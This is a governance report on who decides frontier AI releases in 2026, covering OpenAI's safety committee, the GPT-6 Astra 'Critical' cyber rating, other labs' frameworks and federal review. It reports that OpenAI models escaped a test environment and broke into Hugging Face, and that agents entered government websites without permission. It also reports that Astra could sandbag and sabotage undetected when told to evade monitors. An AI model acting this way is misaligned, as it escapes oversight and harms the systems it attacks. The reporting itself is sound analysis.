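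The agreement with California also requires 21 days' notice to the state before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of its right to appoint directors. The company's senior managers must be available to meet the state attorney general's office every quarter. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also planned quarterly monitoring and told Delaware Public Media (2025), "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit". Neither state gets to approve a model, and neither agreement requires OpenAI to notify the state before a launch.

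### The committee's power to halt a release

The restructuring made the Safety and Security Committee part of the Foundation, not the company. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The memorandum also confirms that the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if a model meets every threshold in OpenAI's framework.

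Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the four-member committee. Altman was a member when OpenAI created it in 2024 but left that September. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter described a remit much wider than the Preparedness Framework's. He said the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which would include harm to people's mental health from a badly designed chatbot.

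There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more information before its final review had also delayed a model. He added that nobody had pushed back. This is more than Anthropic has disclosed about its Trust, and it suggests that the committee routinely reviews models before launch. But Kolter's account doesn't include which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If nobody resisted, it also doesn't show what would happen if Altman refused a request.

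The committee would have several weaknesses in such a dispute. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get, but the committee still depends on OpenAI's staff to tell it about problems. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public, nor is OpenAI's interpretation of "safety and security". The committee's authority also comes from a resolution that the Foundation's board could materially change without California's consent, though it would have to notify the state first.

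In September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. The agreements with both states required a second director who served only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this among Delaware's conditions. With less than two months left, OpenAI had not named that director, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but in a serious dispute most of the Foundation's directors would still be supervising themselves.

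The new structure makes a repeat of 2023 less likely. The old board's main power over the chief executive was to dismiss him, which threatened every employee's job and shares. The committee can hold back one model without removing Altman, which gives employees much less reason to revolt. Directors who support the committee can cite the mission-only rule if investors complain, and the attorneys general could go to court on the Foundation's behalf. But employees can still leave and investors can still withhold money, so a long halt to an important model could bring the same pressure as before, especially if OpenAI goes ahead with a stock market listing, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner.

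### The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

The framework's strictest rule first applied in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible. The company said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. It has not said whether the committee knew about earlier escapes.

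Astra, then in development, had no part in the break-in. But on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

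OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer running the browser. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in any category.

For such a model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which the framework does not contain. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

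OpenAI stopped some of the work, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this late phase of training, a model learns from trial and error. OpenAI also stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools, including the reasoning the model writes out as it goes. If an alert looks serious and staff cannot dismiss it within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

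Other development continued under tighter controls. On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused, and on September 3 it released Astra, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's condition for release. It gave several grounds:

- Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
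- In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards. Astra never did.
- Monitors would check Astra's actions after release and could stop it automatically.
- Only a small group of testers would at first get its most advanced cyber abilities.

These measures are substantial, but the evidence for them came mostly from OpenAI's own tests, and some of the results are worrying. The company found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its detailed safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.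 One reason is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Just before the launch, Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising. The company had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it was choosing safeguards for Astra at the moment it needed them, with no existing standard to meet. OpenAI could reply that its August announcements specified the safeguards and that the framework doesn't say where the standard has to appear. That might satisfy the framework's wording, but OpenAI still set its criteria for acceptable risk after it had seen what the model could do and already planned to release it. OpenAI had promised on August 18 to revise the framework, but it launched Astra before doing so.

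It is also unclear who made these decisions. OpenAI attributes every judgement to "we" in its announcements of August and September 1 and in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have assessed the rating and the safeguards, and Altman or his delegate should have decided whether to release the model. The committee could have halted the launch and evidently did not. OpenAI does not mention in any of these announcements what the group recommended or whether the committee gave its approval. OpenAI also arranged for government agencies to test the model as part of a separate federal review.

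According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), OpenAI delayed Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, so he probably did not oppose what the researchers were asking for. OpenAI did not say whether he, his delegate or the committee made the decision to delay the model.

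## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: frameworks under a parent company or a founder

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, have given no body outside the company's management written power over releases. Their safety frameworks leave the decision to people inside the company, and at each, one or two founders hold most of the votes that elect the board overseeing those people. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

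| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | "The appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer, with a Director of Alignment and Risk | Not named |
| Role of the parent's board | Oversees legal, policy and operational risk through a committee | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | None in the framework |
| Right of anyone outside management to block a release | None in the framework | None in the framework | None in the framework |
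| Founders' share of the votes | Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3% | Mark Zuckerberg, more than 61% | Elon Musk, 85.1% of SpaceX in May 2026 |

### Who approves a release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, has two levels of threshold. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level when it could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. The lower Tracked Capability Levels, new in this version, are meant to catch significant but less severe harm. Staff test a new frontier model against these levels before its first external deployment. They repeat the full assessment for a later version only if it has new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

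If a model reaches either level, staff design safeguards, try to break them and estimate the remaining risk. At a critical level they must also write a safety case. Google can then release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For abilities that could speed up AI research or weaken human control, high-risk uses inside the company need the same approval.

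Google does not identify that function. Its governance section is a single paragraph, in which the company promises clearly allocated responsibilities and "escalation procedures". A staff member at GovAI, an AI policy research institute, reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and welcomed the earlier thresholds and the stronger protection against theft by insiders. But the reviewer found no explanation of who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

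The unnamed function has a lot of room for judgement. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, the function may count that in favor of Google's model. Anthropic and OpenAI attach extra conditions to that kind of argument, but Google does not. If a model poses a serious risk that safeguards have not contained, Google "aims" to share information with the authorities, which would inform a government but give it no say in the decision.

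Meta is much clearer about who decides. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), gives the main role to the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang. Staff first test a model without its safeguards. Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate the danger as critical, high, or moderate or lower, and the rating determines which safeguards the model needs. After staff test those safeguards, either official can ask for more evidence, demand further improvements or approve the release.

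Another part of the framework requires Wang's approval for every deployment, so the director probably cannot release a model alone. The director could hold one back, but reports to Wang and would struggle to keep blocking the release if Wang disagreed. Meta is also developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously. Their reports will go to Wang, the director and an internal governance team, which could be a problem if the complaint is about Wang. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on such reports.

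Meta's April 2026 rewrite of its framework tightened some rules and loosened at least one. Under the previous version, which METR quotes in its comparison of company policies, a model crossed a threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now a model crosses it if it would "substantially contribute" to one, so the rule should cover more models. Meta also added loss of control to the dangers it tests for. But in the old version, Meta explicitly promised to "stop development" of a critical-risk model that it could not make safe. The equivalent sentence in the new version refers only to a table of measures, although Meta says elsewhere that it would develop or deploy a dangerous model once it had validated the safeguards.

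xAI's framework has the least to offer a reader who wants to know who decides. In the version in force since June 30, xAI (2026) promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but does not identify who determines this. Its governance section mentions internal structures and legal reviews. The company assigns "risk owners" to watch for incidents, without naming them or giving them a say over releases.

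The June text also has no numerical thresholds, so xAI has dropped its old rule that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. In December 2025 METR singled out xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, for relying heavily on numerical tests, and xAI (2025) still promised "quantitative thresholds" in the framework it issued at the end of that month. The 1 in 20 rule did not settle who was in charge, but an outsider could have checked a release against it, which is much harder to do with a standard like "acceptable".

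### Founders' votes

Most listed companies give each share one vote. Some founders keep a separate class of shares with ten votes each, which lets them sell most of the company to the public and still choose the board.

Alphabet's shares with ten votes each make up 6.9% of its stock and carry 58.9% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data company's analysis of Alphabet's filings. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7% of all votes. Neither has a majority alone, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, runs the company day to day. But the founders could replace the directors, and through them Pichai, if they agreed that a model was too dangerous to release or that he was being too cautious.

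Other shareholders can do little about this. All ten of their proposals failed in June 2026, including one to give every share an equal vote. That proposal won 31% of the vote overall, but an estimated 96% when the founders' class of ten-vote shares is excluded. The estimate assumes that all the ten-vote shares were voted as the board recommended.

Another proposal, to add AI oversight to the duties of the board's audit committee, would probably have failed even without the founders' votes. It won less than 4% of the vote, and only about 12% on the same estimate without the ten-vote shares. Outside investors want equal votes at Alphabet, but few of them used the votes they have to demand closer supervision of its AI.

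Alphabet opposed the AI proposal partly because its board already had a new Risk and Compliance Committee. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board set up the committee in October 2025 to help it oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee consists entirely of independent directors and met once that year. Its listed duties do not include approving models, and Google DeepMind's framework does not require anyone to show the board a model's test results before launch. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", which may or may not include the board, review changes to the framework.

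Mark Zuckerberg alone controls more than 61% of the votes at Meta, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder resolution hosted by PRI, a network of responsible investors. He is also both chairman and chief executive. Meta's directors could in theory dismiss him over a reckless launch, but he could then replace them. If Wang, the Chief AI Officer, refused to approve a model that Zuckerberg wanted, Zuckerberg could overrule or replace him. He could also stop a launch that everyone else supported. Barchart reports that outside investors' proposals failed at Meta's 2026 annual meeting.

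Musk has an even stronger position at SpaceX. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, holders of ten-vote Class B shares can elect most of the board by themselves. Musk owns 93.6% of those shares, and investingLive (2026) reports that he would remain chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman after the listing. SpaceX would also be exempt from the stock exchange's rule that most directors be independent.

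Only the Class B shareholders can remove Musk from his posts. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which investors pointed out that he could therefore be fired only if he voted against himself. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected that the Class B holders would choose 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share existed. Musk could sell most of his stake and still control the board.

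Musk already ran xAI before SpaceX bought it, so the purchase did not change who decides on releases. But xAI is now part of a company that has to describe its risks to investors. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called SpaceX's filing one of the most significant views yet into the legal problems of running a frontier AI system.

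An investor group complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out departures of xAI staff and a March post in which Musk described xAI as "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The threat of shareholder lawsuits could make xAI more candid, as it seems to have done for Anthropic, but a lawsuit would come long after a model's launch.

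### Decisions on particular models

Meta has published the fullest account of a release decision. On June 3, 2026, it launched Muse Spark Contemplating, a version of its Muse Spark model that reasons for longer and runs several AI agents at once. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) says staff could not rule out that the model would give serious help with chemical or biological weapons if it had no safeguards. They rated that version "high risk". With the safeguards Meta had already built for Muse Spark, they lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", and Meta released the model in the Meta AI app.

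The evidence was reasonably detailed. In one test of dangerous biology questions, the new model refused 95.4% of requests, slightly below Muse Spark's 98.0% but well above some rivals. Outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, helped with the tests. For cyberattacks, Meta relied partly on the fact that people could only chat with the model, not connect it to their own tools.

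Meta says oversight came from "key decision-makers such as" the Chief AI Officer and the director, working with its legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. This matches its framework, whereas outsiders cannot confirm such a match for Google DeepMind or xAI. Meta does not mention the board or any disagreement. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9 and covering the next release, staff again found high risk before safeguards and an acceptable level afterwards, and Meta opened the model to outside developers.

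That same week, Meta released an image generator that let people alter photos from other users' public Instagram accounts without asking them, and many of those users were outraged, as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta's framework did not apply because it covers only catastrophic risks. A separate company-wide review is supposed to ensure that new products are safe enough to launch. Either the reviewers missed the problem or someone decided to launch anyway, and the people in the photos had no say until the tool was public.

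Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" version and published its model card, a short summary of its abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google treated the experimental label as a reason to delay the card, even though the public could already use the model. Under the current framework, a new frontier model needs a capability assessment before its first external deployment, unless the deployment is low-risk, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. The same unnamed governance function decides whether that exception applies.

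xAI went further in July 2025, when it launched Grok 4 with no safety report at all. The company claimed to have tested the model but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). In August it published a safety policy, and it soon broke that policy by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, based this finding on the company's own documents. xAI has not identified who approved either launch. Whoever did was evidently not held back by a policy the company had only just written, and nobody else at xAI who might have objected had the power, or perhaps the wish, to enforce it.

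### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

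The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would still score only 54%.

Governance had the widest gap between what companies do and what they could do. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best answers would score 75%. For risk analysis, it would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis. If so, the usual excuse that the science is immature doesn't apply to governance, since a company can write down who can block a launch without any new science.

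For most of the twelve companies, the researchers found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive post dedicated to risk, scoring 75%. Three other companies mentioned something similar and scored 25%, and the remaining eight, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on whether they involved internal auditors. Meta has since created the post of Director of Alignment and Risk, which might earn it some points now, though an executive who reports to the person approving the launch is not very independent.

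These results are compatible with METR's comparison from the same month, in which all twelve policies included accountability measures. METR recorded whether a policy contained any such measure, while Stelling and colleagues scored how much of an established standard it met. A company can therefore be counted in METR's comparison for a sentence about oversight and still get a low score from Stelling and colleagues.

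The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades companies on more than their frameworks. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and gave grades from A to F. The grades for the five American companies were:

| | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
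|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | F | D |

The governance grade is only a rough guide to who controls releases, because three of its four headings concern whistleblowing. Meta lost marks under those headings for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages the employees its new reporting system is meant to protect. The panel's written recommendations are more useful. The Index recommends that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit, since it remains unclear which internal body could halt a deployment over its leaders' objections. It also recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group.

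The panel found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. The Index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so xAI's F grade does not reflect the framework it adopted at the end of that month. The new framework makes acceptable risk a condition of release, but it probably would not have impressed the panel, which wanted measurable thresholds and a clear decision-maker.

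Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry, and Meta opposes such a body. None of the three companies has yet given an outsider the independent role that both sets of graders wanted.

A company might object to being judged by its written policy because the policy is a poor measure of what it does. There is good evidence for this, since companies have done both less and more than their policies require. xAI broke its policy, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview when no clause required it to. The Index itself reports that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

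Stelling and colleagues accept the point and list it first among their study's limitations. They argue that the text is still worth grading because lawmakers now rely on it. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a vague framework is hard to violate. Specific promises also let outsiders see when a company weakens them in later versions. The researchers conclude that the current frameworks may be better suited to improving a company's own risk management than to holding it to account.

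That defence justifies treating a low governance score as good evidence that outsiders cannot tell who decides, but the score is weak evidence that the decisions are bad. To assess conduct more directly, the Index also uses incidents and a company questionnaire. Google DeepMind and Meta answered the questionnaire, but xAI did not.

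## Federal review by request: the June 2026 executive order and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new GPT-5.6 models from the public. OpenAI disliked the request but complied, although no law required it to. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made federal review of new models voluntary and stated that it created no licensing requirement. When OpenAI launched the models in July, it said the government had given it a green light. The White House replied that companies needed no such permission.

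### The order of June 2

On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies share safety test results with the government. His 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. It directs agencies to strengthen the government's computer systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can share the work of finding and patching software flaws.

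Section 3 of the order, which deals with new models, gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary review framework with developers. The agencies are the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

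| Body | Role in the review of models |
|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop the classified tests and the voluntary framework |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are covered frontier models |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Give advice on the tests, the framework and each designation |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Gives advice on the tests and the framework |
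| CAISI, the testing center inside NIST | Not mentioned |

A model becomes a covered frontier model when the NSA's director decides that its cyber abilities pass a threshold. The threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its next model will qualify and has to ask. The designation alone does not oblige the developer to do anything.

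The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The period ends when the first partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before the public launch. Gizmodo reported that a draft leaked in May allowed up to 90 days. Trump abruptly decided not to sign it, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical to the draft.

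The clause on licensing covers only section 3 of the order. Nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license or permit for new models, so an agency cannot use it as the legal basis for one. But the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, and ten days later the administration used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company could not sue based on the clause alone if officials pressed it too hard.

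### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Before the planned launch, OpenAI showed officials what the models could do. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release them first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On June 24, Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to an Axios source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

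The limited preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Accounts differ on how the government vetted them. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s government chaperone* quotes a staff memo, obtained by The Information, in which Altman described the government as "approving access customer by customer". WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports a milder account from OpenAI's executives, who told reporters that the company sent the government a list and got feedback, and that they could not share how the White House was making its choices. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI dropped anyone the government objected to, but neither OpenAI nor the government has disclosed whether that happened.

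OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. The company had agreed to a limited preview because it considered this the best route to a wider release within weeks.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. CAISI had tested OpenAI's models before, and OpenAI's April safety report for GPT-5.5 included a section on CAISI's cyber tests. This time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after the testing and a round of meetings with senior officials.

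On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch GPT-5.6 publicly, and late that night the company announced a launch date of July 9. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

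On launch day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, who included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Smillie (2026) points out in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not describe the changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) may describe one of them. It reports that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. But OpenAI presents this as its own cautious approach to a new model, so the stronger safeguards may be unrelated to the government talks.

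It is fairly clear that two White House offices made the request, the Commerce and Treasury secretaries held talks with Altman, and CAISI tested the models. The NSA, whose director makes the main decision under the order, does not appear in these accounts. The government has not published what CAISI tested for, what result would have been good enough, or who decided to drop the objection.

OpenAI wanted a normal launch, but the government got its way without a legal order, and the public got the models 13 days later than it otherwise would have. It is hard to judge how far this power extends, because the delay was a fairly small concession and OpenAI might have refused to wait six months.

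### The unpublished framework and GPT-6 Astra

The voluntary framework did not yet exist when the White House delayed GPT-5.6. On August 3 an official said the framework had been ready by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House did not publish the framework. The official told Axios that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

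The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies that saw it have been working essentially from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

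Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, and one source summed up the government's definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

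In September, companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would examine their models. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker might learn from them. But the government could, without revealing the tests, publish who conducts a review, how long it takes and what happens if the reviewers object. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

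The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, although early review matters more for them because they can't be recalled after release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open models. That might not help much with Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models, because the system depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that smaller American developers fear the framework will entrench closed models from a few dominant companies by making them look government-approved.

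Three days after the August meeting, OpenAI gave its first warning about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities and promised to work with government agencies to test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1 the government was in the small group with full access to Astra's cyber abilities (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, 2026), making it one of the model's first users as well as its reviewer.

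The day before the launch, Altman confirmed the review in an interview with Axios for *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." He called it productive but did not name the agency that examined the model or describe its findings.

OpenAI did not mention the government's review in its September 1 case for releasing Astra, and it attributed the delay to the Hugging Face break-in and its own safety work. Since the company was already holding the model back, the delay is weak evidence of what officials can do when a developer wants to release a model.

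### Whether voluntary review became licensing

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy as a White House adviser, thinks the order created a compulsory licensing system that is voluntary only in name. Ball first made this argument when Trump signed the order and returned to it in *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay written during the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Ball was about to join OpenAI, as the essay acknowledges, and so had a personal interest in the company's dealings with the government.

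Ball's main complaint is that nobody knows what a company must do to get a license. He thinks even officials could not name the safeguards that would make them comfortable with a public release of a model as capable as Mythos. Without a standard, officials have no way to conclude that a model is safe enough, so Ball expected them to refuse every request until the government wrote a standard. He doubted that it had the expertise to write a good one soon.

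Ball argued that delay does damage in the meantime. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every lost week is expensive. Companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, which makes no sense if the government lets only a hundred companies use the best models. Delay may also make models less safe, because developers improve their safeguards by seeing how large numbers of people use the models. His most serious worry is that if only the government and a few big companies have the best AI, people who are already powerful will gain a greater advantage, and the public will not be able to see how they use AI.

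Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school's AI lab, also criticized the government's actions, calling them "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Critics in that article also warned that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favor some companies over others. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, instead warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race.

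The administration says it only made a request. Nobody has pointed to a law that OpenAI would have broken by launching GPT-5.6 on June 26, so the official who denied granting permission was probably right, legally. But the request came about two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. OpenAI had good reason to think that a refusal might bring a similar order, even if no official threatened one. In July, Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and companies that want to avoid trouble will probably keep doing the same.

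Ball was wrong to expect the government always to say no. It dropped its objection to GPT-5.6 eleven days after the preview began, well before it had finished the framework. But he was right that there was no standard. OpenAI needed the government's agreement in practice and got it, but other developers cannot learn from the case what they would have to do to get the same result. Altman had said he would support such reviews if they were "understandable, fair and quick". The review of GPT-5.6 was reasonably quick, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was fair.

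There is still a case for the government's involvement with GPT-5.6. Even Ball agrees with the administration that something must be done about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI's own tests partly support that concern. Sol found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with the building blocks of an attack, though it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The government can also draw on classified knowledge of threats. A staged release gives defenders a head start, which was the purpose of Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April.

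Twelve days after GPT-5.6's public launch, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Sol and an unreleased model had taken part. This strengthens the case for outside scrutiny, since a model that federal testers had just examined proved capable of attacking a real company. But the attack happened during OpenAI's internal testing, and the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. The August framework does little about the danger from models in internal use, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. By then, a company may have been using the model internally for weeks.

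### CAISI's capacity

CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but the order put other agencies in charge of designing the reviews. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal considered the order a win for Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About a week after Trump signed it, Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models while they implemented the order.

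Ball writes that senior officials fired CAISI's director in April, even though he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and was the only person Ball knew in the administration with experience at a frontier company. Ball also repeats reports that the remaining staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not even communicate with other agencies. It is unclear how long the order lasted. CAISI was testing GPT-5.6 by early July, so officials must have lifted the order or made an exception by then.

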